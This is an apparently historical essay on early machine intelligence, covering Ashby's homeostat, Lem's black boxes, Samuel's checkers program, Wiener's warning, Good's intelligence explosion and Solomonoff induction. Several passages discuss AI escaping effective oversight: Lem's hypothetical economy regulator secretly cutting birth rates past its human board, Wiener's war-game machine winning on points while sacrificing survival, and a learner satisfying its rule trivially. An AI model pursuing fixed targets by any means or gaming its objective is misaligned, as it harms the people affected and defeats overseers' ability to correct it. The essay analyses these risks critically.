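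This defines intelligence by performance, and the definition is too broad. The secretary made the larger selection, but mostly because the directory was in alphabetical order. A burglar who tries a thousand keys until one opens the door has selected as much as a locksmith who recognises the right key at once. Ashby seems to have seen the problem. According to the introduction to his papers, he later held that high intelligence also requires using information efficiently. That would rank the locksmith above the burglar, and the homeostat rather low, but a method can be efficient even if nobody understands it.

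### Inferring a machine from outside

Ashby also worked out how to study a machine that nobody can open. The observer chooses which inputs to use and which outputs to watch, writes down what happens at each moment, and looks for regularities in the record. According to Ashby, everything anyone can learn about the machine is in that record.

Suppose a sealed box has a button and a lamp, and the observer writes down the state of both once a second:

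| Second | Button | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | off |
| 2 | not pressed | on |
| 3 | pressed | on |
| 4 | not pressed | off |
| 5 | not pressed | off |

The lamp changes by the next second if she presses the button, and otherwise stays as it was. Her record covers all four combinations of button and lamp, so if the box always behaves the same way in the same state, she can now predict it completely.

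She still does not know what is in the box. It could contain an electrical relay, a ratchet, or a clerk with orders to switch the lamp on or off. She cannot tell these apart by any test that uses only the button and the lamp. Nor can she rule out that the lamp will stop responding after the thousandth press, because she has pressed the button only twice.

Now suppose that the box contains a toothed wheel, and that the lamp changes only on every second press. When the observer presses the button with the lamp off, the lamp sometimes comes on and sometimes does not. She can predict it again if she counts earlier presses, and she will probably say that the box remembers them. A mechanic who can see the wheel doesn't need to count, because he can predict the lamp from the present position of the wheel and the button. Ashby concluded that memory, in this sense, depends partly on how much the observer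 can see.

He suspected the same was true of some of the brain's more impressive properties, including foresight and intelligence. They may look miraculous only because nobody can observe everything that produces them.

### Two limits

Ashby presented these ideas on 23 July 1956 to four listeners at the Dartmouth summer workshop, which many people regard as the beginning of artificial intelligence. Grace Solomonoff prints notes that two of them took in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. According to the mathematician Trenchard More's notes, Ashby stressed that a simple machine seems remarkable when part of its mechanism is hidden.

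Opacity is a poor reason to admire a machine. A visitor who sees only the homeostat's four magnets might watch someone reverse a wire, see the magnets swing wildly and then recover, and conclude that the machine had worked out what was wrong, only because he couldn't see the mechanism. If he took the cover off, he would see switches stepping through a list. Weizenbaum's ELIZA later impressed people because they too couldn't see how it worked. But the cover doesn't change how much selecting the homeostat does, so by Ashby's definition the machine is just as intelligent with the cover off as with it on.

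The notes also record two limits of the homeostat. Ray Solomonoff, who was then working on machines that learn from examples, wrote that it had no memory of earlier solutions, so returning to a problem after solving another took as long as before. More wrote that the solving time grew exponentially with the number of units. If each switch has an even chance of being in a suitable position, and the machine settles only when all of them are, four units need 16 trials on average and twenty need about a million. With a hundred units, at one trial a second, the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

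Ashby knew this objection and answered it in several ways in the 1956 paper. A search can take place in a model instead of the real thing. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier found Neptune in months with pencil and paper, where a search with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. Knowledge from earlier problems can rule out large regions of the search, although a machine would need memory for this, which the homeostat lacked. Some problems can also be split into parts and solved separately. If a thousand components have a hundred possible values each, trying every combination at one a second would take a number of years with 1,993 digits, and a machine a million million times faster would still need a number of years with 1,981 digits. If each component can be set separately, there are only 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day.

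Ashby thought that social and economic problems often split into parts in this way, but he admitted that the question needed more study. According to Solomonoff's notes, John McCarthy, who organised the workshop, thought that speeding up the search was the only real problem, and Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about it. Because they understood the homeostat, they could tell without building a hundred-unit version that it would fail.

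### Lem's jumper

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem took Ashby's amplifier as his starting point in *Summa Technologiae*, a book of speculation about technology published in 1964 and in English in 2013. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* quotes Lem as saying that the book "sank without a trace".

Lem thought that nobody could use a complete plan to build a machine cleverer than themselves, because the plan would limit the machine's intelligence. But people might build one without a plan, by treating it as a black box and asking only for results. He wrote that an ordinary engineer will not jump over a ditch until he has measured gravity and the strength of his own muscles. The new kind of engineer jumps, and if he reaches the other side he has solved the problem. His brain has in some sense done the mathematics of the jump, but he could not write it down.

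Lem wrote that every human being, like the jumper, is an example of a device "that can be used without knowing its algorithm". Evolution gave us the ability to think because it was useful, but no understanding of how we think, because that understanding was not useful. So the brain proves that such devices are possible and that they can be produced without designs or calculations.

Lem saw that this would be a new situation. People once understood both what their tools did and how they were made. In an industrial society no one understands every device, but someone understands each one, so society as a whole has the complete knowledge. No one at all would understand a black box of the kind Lem imagined.

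Lem had only weak evidence that people could build one. Someone had fed powdered iron to single-celled pond animals so that a magnet outside the aquarium could steer them. The result was a system with an input and an output, made from parts that nobody fully understood. But it did nothing useful, and Lem admitted that such trials had led to no breakthrough. He also raised the objection that nature had needed billions of years of trial and error to produce the brain. His only answer was to try every available route.

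*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. This is fair for the general idea. Lem expected people to evolve intelligent machines instead of designing them, and he considered the perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple shapes, a promising candidate. Engineers now make opaque systems by training them.

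Lem was less clear about whether anyone could understand such a box. At first he wrote that its designer will not know how it works, mainly because he will not need to. A few pages later he wrote that no one can know. His reason was that an algorithm must give the same result in the same situation, whereas a brain or a society may act differently the second time. But a mechanic can completely explain the box with the toothed wheel, which also acts differently the second time. If large systems are beyond human understanding, the reason is therefore their size.

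Brown also quotes a passage in which Lem imagines a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers, much like Block's list-searching machine. Lem thought it would understand nothing, but he then had its designer improve it step by step, adding the ability to link facts and draw conclusions, until it became an ordinary intelligent machine. He thought no one could say at which step consciousness arose. Whether the designer can still follow the machine doesn't matter at any step.

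### Farming information

Later in the book Lem proposed to automate science through what he called "information farming". A device would collect facts, generalise from them, test each generalisation on new facts, and pass the surviving theories to human experts.

Lem did not want an electronic copy of a scientist, because he had a low opinion of the brain as a tool for building theories. A skier's brain controls hundreds of variables at once and handles far more information than a mathematician's does in the same time, but it can do this only for its own body. People can consciously manage only a few variables, so their theories contain only a few and work badly for weather and societies. Lem pointed out that nature solves the problem of many bodies pulling on one another without mathematics, simply because the bodies move. He wondered whether a machine could process information in a similar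 way.

To show what a theory would amount to, Lem described a game between two mathematicians. One plays Nature and shows pairs of numbers through a window. The other, the Scientist, has to work out the rule. In the harder version, Nature picks one of fifty operations at random each time, and some of them depend on whether the player's left ear itches. Two rules always hold: the first number is smaller than the second, and a zero stands next to an odd digit. The Scientist will find these two rules and can learn to make rough predictions about the rest, but he will never find a formula for the operations that depend on the itch. He may also conclude that Nature likes zeros, when in fact the player was instructed to follow the rule about them.

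Lem's plan applies Ashby's method to the universe, treating it as the black box. If human theories are only successful guesses about a box that nobody can open, a theory may be no worse for coming from a machine. But Lem's device would deliver its theories to experts, and he insisted that information always has an addressee. People would still have to understand the theories, but not how the device found them.

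### The regulator and the tooth medicine

Lem was much more cautious about giving a black box power. He began with a proposal by the cyberneticist Stafford Beer for a steel mill with an automatic "brain" that would keep the company in business as prices and demand changed. Such a box might sack workers or bankrupt its competitors. Someone can ask a human manager about the consequences at every stage. Lem thought nobody could question the box in this way, although he added that human managers often do not know the consequences either.

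He then imagined a larger box that regulates a whole economy and must maintain the standard of living. It calculates that the population is growing too fast and decides to reduce the number of births by adding a harmless chemical to the drinking water. But its builders have programmed it to announce its plans, and a board of human advisers stops this one.

Some time later the box detects that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. The medicine alters a gene, which has no effect until it is combined with a second gene altered by a popular treatment for baldness. The box has no information about genes. It reports the correlation to the board, whose scientists test the tooth medicine on animals. The animals are not given the baldness treatment, so the scientists find no effect on fertility. The box promotes the medicine and the birth rate falls.

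Lem blamed the nature of the black box, but the advisers in this story would have learned nothing new by following every step of its working. They would have found the correlation it had already reported to them, that births were lower where people took the medicine. Nobody understood the relevant human biology. A simple program that anyone could read would do the same harm if it pursued the same goal with the same statistics. The story is a good argument against letting any machine pursue a few fixed targets by whatever means work. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, whom Lem cites, had the same worry. The argument applies directly to Ashby's amplifier, since a government could meet an unemployment target in many ways that the user would hate and had not thought to exclude.

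Lem concluded that black boxes should help scientists to study society, but that decisions should remain in human hands. Besides the risk of accidents, his reasons were that a society's goals change and that its members want to know where the whole is going as well as what they are supposed to do. But his own story suggests that human control may not achieve much, since the board could stop the box but did not know when to do so. Lem also warned that if the board stopped the box too often, there would be little point in having a regulator.

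### Trusting a brain and trusting a box

Lem's analogy implies that a patient who trusts a surgeon should be equally willing to trust a machine with no known algorithm, since neither the patient nor the surgeon knows how the surgeon's brain works. But the patient knows a great deal about surgeons. Their brains are like his own, and long experience has shown how such brains go wrong when people are tired, drunk or frightened. Other doctors have watched this surgeon work, and she has a career to lose. He can also ask her why she wants to operate. Although Lem was right that introspection is unreliable, her answer commits her to claims that another doctor can check.

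Lem treated the billions of years of trial and error behind the brain only as a difficulty for anyone who wants to build one, but they also tested brains in the world where people use them and removed many that failed. A new machine has had no such test. It may have come through a search of its own, as the homeostat did, but that shows only that it suits the conditions of the search. For example, the homeostat that settled with the glass fibre in place failed as soon as Ashby removed the fibre.

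Testing can justify some trust in a machine that doesn't explain what it does. Guide dogs cannot give reasons either, but blind people rely on them in traffic because trainers have tested them on real streets. Past tests are reliable evidence as long as new situations resemble the old ones. We have a fair idea of which differences matter for dogs and people, but at first nobody knows this for a new kind of machine. The observer with the button and the lamp could press the button 999 times and still have to open the box to know in advance what the thousandth press would do.

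## Samuel's checkers program and Wiener's warning

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent much of his spare time in the 1950s on a program that played checkers (draughts) and learned from its games. By 1959 it could beat him. Samuel could read everything it had learned, which was a list of stored positions and a short column of numbers.

### How the program learned

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* first describes a version of Samuel's program that plays without learning. It looks at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture is pending. It scores each position it reaches, then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. The score is a weighted sum of features of the board, such as which side has more pieces and which has more squares to move to.

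Samuel then added rote learning. The program stored positions from its games, along with the score it had computed for each by looking ahead. If it later reached a stored position while looking three moves ahead, the stored score already covered three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. By 1959 it had about 53,000 positions on tape, and it deleted those it seldom used. It learned to play good openings and to recognise won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel thought improving it would take at least twenty times as many positions.

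His other method adjusted the weights. He listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved uninformative. For training, he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with weights that no small change would improve.

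To let Alpha correct its weights without a teacher, Samuel relied on the fact that a score found by looking ahead is usually more accurate than a score for the position as it stands. After each pair of moves, Alpha compared its earlier score with the score it now got by looking ahead. For each feature it kept a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that recorded how often the feature had pointed in the direction the score later moved.

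Here is one update with invented numbers. Suppose the pieces are even and the program uses only two other features. Mobility favours the program by 1, and control of the centre favours its opponent by 3. With weights of 16 for mobility and 4 for the centre, the score is 16 × 1 + 4 × (−3) = 4. One move later, the program looks ahead and gets a score of −20. The score has fallen by 24, so the first score was too high. The mobility term had wrongly raised it, and the centre term had correctly lowered it.

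Early in training, each coefficient *C* moves a sixteenth of the way towards 1 if its feature was right, and towards −1 if it was wrong:

new *C* = old *C* + (±1 − old *C*) / 16.

The program then gives the feature with the largest coefficient a fixed maximum weight, here 16. To get another feature's weight, it divides the largest coefficient by that feature's coefficient, rounds the result down to a whole number *n*, and divides the maximum weight by 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

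| Feature | Old coefficient | New coefficient | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.40 | 0.3125 | 16 | 16 |
| Centre | 0.20 | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |

The old coefficients differed by a factor of 2, so mobility had four times the weight of the centre. The new ones differ by a factor of 1.25, so mobility now has twice the weight. The new weights give the earlier position a score of 16 − 24 = −8, closer to the score the program found by looking ahead. In Samuel's first tests, the real program changed its weights about twenty times a game.

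This rule makes scores agree with later scores, but it doesn't ensure that the program learns to win. Samuel noticed that a program could satisfy it by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes. He prevented this by giving piece advantage a fixed weight that the program could not alter. If he had reversed its sign, he wrote, the program would have kept getting better at give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces.

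### How well it played

Samuel reported that the program needed only 8 or 10 hours of play to become better than its author, though he later called himself "not a very good checker player". In the first 28 training games, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign. By the end, people who played the program described it as better than average. After some changes to the learning rule, a second series of games went more steadily. The program's openings still tended to be weak, and after 28 games it could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

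Samuel's program won its most famous victory in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the game with comments by Jonathan Schaeffer, who analysed it with his program Chinook. Nealey did not win the Connecticut championship until four years later, and he lost to the program because of a gross blunder. The program then blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won the rematch with one win and five draws.

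The program did worse against the best players. Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game at the board. According to Schaeffer, the program lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury, in 1966. Whichever account is right, the program had not mastered checkers. But many people came to believe it had, and in 1992 an official at a Canadian funding agency asked Schaeffer whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

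The experts who advised Samuel could not put their immense knowledge of the game into words. Samuel thought that the better a player was, the more confused and intuitive his approach looked to an ordinary observer. He could read his program's weights, but could not get a comparable list from the people who beat it. Anyone who required intelligent play to be understandable would have to rank the program above the champions on that count, even though it played worse.

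### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought the checkers program showed that makers could lose control of their machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief, close to Lovelace's objection, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He argued that machines can overcome "some of the limitations of their designers", which may make them both effective and dangerous. He reported that people who had played against learning programs found them original in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

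Wiener allowed that people might be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour "sooner or later". But this might take them longer than the machine takes to act, or even several generations, and by then it could be too late to stop the machine.

By Samuel's figures, his program usually had about 30 seconds for a move and needed 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 features, so it could score at most 4,000 positions per move. The arithmetic is easy, but a person who took a minute over each position would need almost 67 hours to check a single move, and the game would be over long before then.

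In checkers, the delay can only lose a game, but Wiener worried about cases where the consequences would be worse. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he doesn't feel where his limbs are. The operator may likewise have a switch that stops the machine but not know in time that he should use it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

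The bottle factory is a poor example of the danger of opacity, because its owner could know exactly how every machine in it worked. He chose a bad goal, and he could have discovered the problem by looking in the warehouse. As in Lem's story about the tooth medicine, following the machine's calculations would not have helped much.

Wiener's example of nuclear war is better. A machine cannot learn from a series of real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules of the game rewarded the wrong things, the machine might learn to win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Its victories in training would look like success, and a real war would expose the mistake too late to correct it. Here, understanding what the machine had learned might reveal a mistake that tests had missed.

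Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the performance of machines. If people could not interfere with a machine once it had started, he wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that they had given it the goal they really wanted. People can also limit a machine without understanding it. A fuse cuts off a current faster than a person could react, even if the householder doesn't know what caused the fault. But someone must know in advance what a safeguard should detect, which is harder to know when a machine finds new strategies.

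Wiener's warning does not commit him to the view that intelligence must be understandable, because it depends on machines being capable whether or not anyone understands them. He expected machines to become more capable while people lost track of how they reached their conclusions. He compared this to slavery, in which a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

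### Samuel's reply

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are those the programmer specified in advance or others derived from them by the programmer's rules.

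Samuel gave his program the rules of checkers, the method of looking ahead, the list of features, the rule for changing the weights, and the aim of gaining pieces, but not the weights themselves. In his 1959 paper, he wrote that their correct signs and relative sizes were unknown at the start. After 42 games of the second series, the program gave the largest weight, 2<sup>18</sup>, to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. The next largest, 2<sup>16</sup>, went to kings in the centre. Samuel could print and read these numbers, but he could not have written them down beforehand.

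Samuel was right if "put in" means only that the program's behaviour follows from its instructions and the games it has played. The same is true of every program that works properly, so it isn't evidence for or against any program's intelligence. If "put in" means that the programmer already knew what would come out, Samuel's own program is a counterexample. Turing had already answered Lovelace's objection in much the same way.

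The program's weights only partly explain its play. Solomonoff prints a note from Samuel's talk at the Dartmouth workshop on 6 August 1956, which records that the program played well even when its evaluator was "seriously wrong". Samuel's 1959 paper suggests that this is because the quality of a program's scores matters less the further ahead it looks. A program that badly overvalues the centre can still avoid losing a piece if its search reaches the capture. Good play therefore does not show that the weights are a sound theory of checkers, and even correct weights would not explain a particular move without the positions the program examined. Sometimes a short explanation is enough, such as that every other move would have lost a piece, but often the choice depends on small differences among thousands of scores. AlphaZero, a much later program for chess and other games, also combines learned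 scores with looking ahead.

Samuel's argument about intentions was stronger. He chose the program's goal, and changing one sign would have made it pursue the opposite goal. But Wiener's warning does not require a machine with a will of its own. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that does only what its instructions require can cause the same kind of disaster, so Samuel's reply does not answer this part of the warning.

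Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently expected readers to reject both. Turing took the second possibility seriously. If it is true, working mechanically cannot count against a machine's intelligence without also counting against ours.

More than twenty years later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still rejected Wiener's warning. He called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. But Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, complained that AI systems still generally showed no noticeable learning. Wiener's article was largely about machines that learn, so if hardly any existed, the lack of disasters was weak evidence that he had been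 wrong.

In the 1983 talk, Samuel also repeated what he had called a paradox in 1962, that to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". This resembles Wang's argument that the builder of an intelligent machine must already understand the principles of intelligence. Samuel understood his program's learning rule, but he did not have to be better than the program at checkers.

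### A machine that designs machines

The mathematician I. J. Good described a case in which people might not understand even a machine's design. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence "would be left far behind" (quoted by organism.earth).

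I. J. Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the first ultraintelligent machine. His argument does not require people to understand the machines that this first one designs. They might still understand some of them, because a clever designer can produce a simple design, but there is little reason to expect this if human intelligence is left far behind.

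Samuel's program had already improved its own successors in a small way, since Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha proved better, but this produced no intelligence explosion. Samuel explained in 1967 that the method learned quickly at first but soon approached a plateau, because the program could choose only from the list of features he had given it.

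## Solomonoff's induction machine and AI built from explicit rules

In September 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on "artificial intelligence", a name John McCarthy had chosen for the project. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every part of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

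The conjecture ties building intelligence to describing it. Someone works out exactly what reasoning or learning consists of, and a programmer turns that description into a program. But a precise description need not be understandable to people. The ten billion weights of a large junk mail filter describe a way of sorting mail precisely enough for a computer to carry it out, but no person could understand them. In 1955 people wrote almost every program by hand, so they had little reason to distinguish precise descriptions from understandable ones.

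The proposers defined their goal by behaviour. Grace Solomonoff quotes a sentence, missing from Ray Solomonoff's copy of the proposal, in which they described the problem as making a machine act in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". A machine that behaved this way would meet the goal even if nobody had described how it did so.

The workshop ran for about eight weeks in the summer of 1956, with three to eight people present on most days. Ashby spoke about his homeostat. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled "no real joint work" and results from only two computer programs, Samuel's checkers player and the Logic Theorist by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw.

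### The case for programs people can read

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. If the theorem followed in one step from a statement the program already had, the proof was finished. Otherwise the program looked for another statement from which the theorem would follow, and tried to prove that. Trying every possible proof in order would have taken far too long, so Newell and Simon gave the program rules of thumb, called heuristics, for choosing what to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

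Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop that one is needed, so the next goal is to find a telephone.

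They offered this program as a theory of how people think. They asked students to talk aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the transcripts with a printout of the program's steps. If a student did something the program would not have done, the theory was wrong at that point, and they could look for the rule responsible. A network of artificial neurons might have solved just as many problems, but they could not have compared its steps with a student's if nobody could describe them.

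This is a good argument that a theory of intelligence must be understandable to people, but it gives no reason to deny that the unreadable network is intelligent.

McCarthy had a more practical reason for wanting explicit programs. In 1958 he proposed the Advice Taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and deduce from them what to do. He held that before a program can learn something, it "must first be capable of being told it". If such a program planned trips to the airport, telling it that a bridge was closed would change every plan that would have used the bridge. By contrast, an expert who wanted to advise Samuel's checkers program would have had to ask Samuel to turn the advice into a feature of the board.

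McCarthy was right about the learning programs of his day, but a program can take advice without being readable. People can now tell a language model in plain English that the bridge is closed, and it can suggest another road, although nobody can read its weights as a list of sentences.

Marvin Minsky, another of the proposers, had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks that learn. In a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Why I changed from bottom-up to top-down thinking*, he recalled that he gave them up in the mid-1950s because of an idea from Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff had told him that the best way to make a prediction is to find the simplest Turing machine (in effect, the simplest program) that produces what has been observed. Minsky decided that nobody could design an intelligent machine without "some sort of top-down theory" of how it should behave. He thought designers should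 work out what a smart machine does, then what machinery could do it, and only at the end ask how neurons might supply it.

Minsky wanted the builder to know what the machine is for, which is much less demanding than understanding how the finished machine works. Engineers who train a network to predict the next word of a text know exactly what they want it to do but cannot follow what it has learned. It is doubtful that even knowing the purpose is necessary, since evolution produced brains without using any theory.

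The approach depended on people finding the descriptions they needed. Most early researchers expected to learn how humans think within years, according to a history quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016). In a 1957 talk, also quoted there, Simon said the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Yet the experts who advised Samuel could not put their knowledge of checkers into words, and programmers can only write down rules that someone can state.

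### Continuing a sequence

Solomonoff wanted machines to find the rules themselves. His outline for the Dartmouth summer began with the question "What is probability?", and he circulated a paper there called "An Inductive Inference Machine". Induction means drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he later wrote that a heuristic programmer discovers how he himself would solve a problem, then writes a program to simulate himself. Solomonoff was looking for a way to let the machine discover the programmer's method.

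Ray Solomonoff thought the General Problem Solver had a serious defect. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he wrote that if you gave it a problem it had solved with great difficulty the day before, it would solve it the same way and take just as long. In his view, it could not learn and had no concept of probability.

At Dartmouth, Solomonoff asked McCarthy how a machine could continue a sequence of symbols. McCarthy suggested imagining that you open a door in an old house and find a computer printing your sequence. When it reaches the end of what you have, you would surely bet that the next symbol it prints is the next one in your sequence. According to the obituary by Gács and Vitányi, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the participants discussed the idea no further. It has a gap, because many programs print the same beginning and then continue differently.

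Solomonoff's answer, which he published in 1960, was to use all of them. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and suppose that every program is a string of 0s and 1s. Someone chooses the bits by tossing a coin. A particular program of *L* bits then comes up with probability 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so short programs are more likely than long ones. The algorithmic probability of a string *x* is the chance that the computer's output will begin with *x*:

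*P*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−*L*(*s*)</sup>

The sum runs over every program *s* whose output begins with *x*, leaving out those that only add superfluous bits to a shorter program that already works. To predict the next symbol, you compare the two ways in which the string could continue. If *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is

*P*(*x*1) / (*P*(*x*0) + *P*(*x*1)).

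Suppose the string so far is 010101, and only three programs produce it:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 8/256 | 01 repeated for ever | 0 |
| B | 7 bits | 2/256 | 010101, then only 1s | 1 |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 010101, then only 0s | 0 |

The weights add up to 11/256, which is the algorithmic probability of the string. Programs A and C predict a 0 and have 9/11 of the total weight, so the probability of a 0 is about 82%. If a 0 comes next, B is ruled out. A has 8/9 of the remaining weight and predicts a 1, while C has 1/9 and predicts another 0. On a real universal computer, infinitely many programs would contribute, but the arithmetic is the same.

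Some programs are theories that give only probabilities, such as "0 comes up 70% of the time". Solomonoff multiplied the weight of such a theory by the probability it gave to the data so far. Suppose a string of 20 symbols contains 14 zeros. The theory that 0 and 1 are equally likely takes, say, 2 bits to write down, and the 70% theory takes 6. The 70% theory fits the string better, but not by enough to make up for its extra length, so the simpler theory has about three times its weight. If the string grows to 200 symbols with the same proportion of zeros, the 70% theory has nearly 900,000 times the weight of the simpler one.

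Solomonoff also proved that the method works. If a random process produces the sequence, and a program of *k* bits can describe that process, then the method's expected total error is at most about 0.35*k*, however long the sequence becomes. The error at each step is the square of the difference between the true probability of a 1 and the predicted probability. If *k* is 100, the expected total is at most about 35, so on average the predicted probability is wrong by a half or more at no more than about 140 steps.

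### A crowd of models

Related methods keep only the model with the best combination of shortness and fit. Solomonoff granted that using a single model makes little difference when it is far better than the rest. When several are about equally good, relying on the best one leads to overconfidence. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, compared his weighted sum to the average of a crowd's guesses about an ox's weight, which is often better than the best individual guess.

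A person can keep programs A, B and C in mind, but not an endless list of programs, most of which correspond to no idea anyone has ever had. So in general the best predictor is not a theory that a scientist could learn and teach. She could still understand the rule for combining the programs, which takes one line, and she could read any short program on the list. But the prediction comes from the whole list, which she could not survey. If a single short program has nearly all the weight, as may happen when the data follow a simple law, she can understand that program and ignore the others with little loss of accuracy.

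Solomonoff nevertheless thought that having many models increases understanding, writing that they give us "many different ways to understand our data". He described a very conventional scientist as one who knows his subject only through the theory then in fashion, and compared this position to Ireland's when it depended on too few varieties of potato. A more creative scientist, in his account, knows the subject in many ways, including through theories that others have discarded. When the accepted theory fails, this scientist takes the old ones apart and builds new candidates from the pieces.

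He planned to give machines the same advantage. If a machine finds two solutions to each of ten problems, it has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to combine them into an account of all ten. It would keep perhaps the 30 shortest accounts and use them together on the next problem.

To understand something, in this sense, is to have a good stock of ideas for building the next theory. This is useful, and historians of science could give examples of discarded ideas that were later revived. But it only helps those who can use the ideas. Thirty short accounts would give a physicist thirty ways of looking at her data. If each account were a billion bits long, she would learn nothing from them, though the machine could still use them.

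### Why nobody can compute it

No computer can calculate algorithmic probability exactly. To find every program that prints a given string, you have to run them all, and some run for a long time without printing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether such a program will eventually print the string or run for ever. Solomonoff gave the example of a short program that takes a number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 4 or less. When he wrote in 2009, people had tried every starting number up to sixty million and the program had always stopped, but no one knew whether it would stop for every number.

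No better method could avoid the problem, because every predictor that a computer can run fails on some sequence that follows a definite rule. One such sequence always continues with whichever of two symbols the predictor rates less likely, so the predictor's error is at least one half at every step, forever. Solomonoff concluded that a predictor that eventually finds every regularity must be incomputable, and he called this a feature, not a bug.

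The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of argument. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents the theory as an attempt to meet two plausible demands about what a universal predictor should be able to compute. He generalises an argument of Hilary Putnam's to argue that the attempt fails. He also criticises the claims that the theory justifies preferring simple hypotheses and that it gives machine learning an ideal to aim at.

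Solomonoff defended his method by arguing that practical forecasters need only approximations. He compared these to the fractions people used for √2 long before they understood why no fraction equals it. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because we can work out how far a fraction is from √2, but nobody can find a useful limit on how far an approximation is from the true algorithmic probability. A forecaster can still test her approximation on data she has held back, which tells her roughly how well it will predict. She can then tell whether it is better than her last one, but not whether a much better one exists.

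Solomonoff's reply is enough for someone who wants useful forecasts. But it does not show that the approximations a computer can reach in practice are much like the ideal, and the guarantee about errors applies only to the ideal.

Many scientists hope for a "Final Theory" that will put an end to revisions. Solomonoff wrote that with finite computing resources we can never be certain we have found it, because a better program may still be running. This limit differs from the one Humphreys described, which comes from the speed and memory of human beings. It would also apply to a species with far better memories or to a computer the size of a planet.

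### Teaching a machine one no longer follows

Solomonoff spent much of his career on a practical system that would approximate algorithmic probability and learn from a planned sequence of problems. At first its trainer understands it very well and can estimate how long it will need to solve a problem. If a solution the trainer knows takes *T* seconds to test and the machine assigns it probability *P*, the machine will need at most about *T*/*P* seconds to find a solution. If *T* is a millionth of a second and *P* is 10<sup>−16</sup>, that limit is more than 300 years, so the problem is too hard. If easier problems first raise *P* to 10<sup>−8</sup>, the limit falls to about 100 seconds.

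Solomonoff expected that the trainer of any very intelligent machine would eventually no longer understand it in enough detail to work out *P*. The trainer would then treat it like a human student, noticing which problems it found easy, inferring what it had learned, and choosing the next problems accordingly. Turing had predicted that the teacher of his child machine would be similarly ignorant of how it worked. Solomonoff mentioned this ignorance as a practical matter and gave no sign of thinking it would make the machine less intelligent. For leaps the trainer could not break into smaller steps, Solomonoff allowed a little "Brain Surgery", programming the missing function in directly, though he hoped to avoid it.

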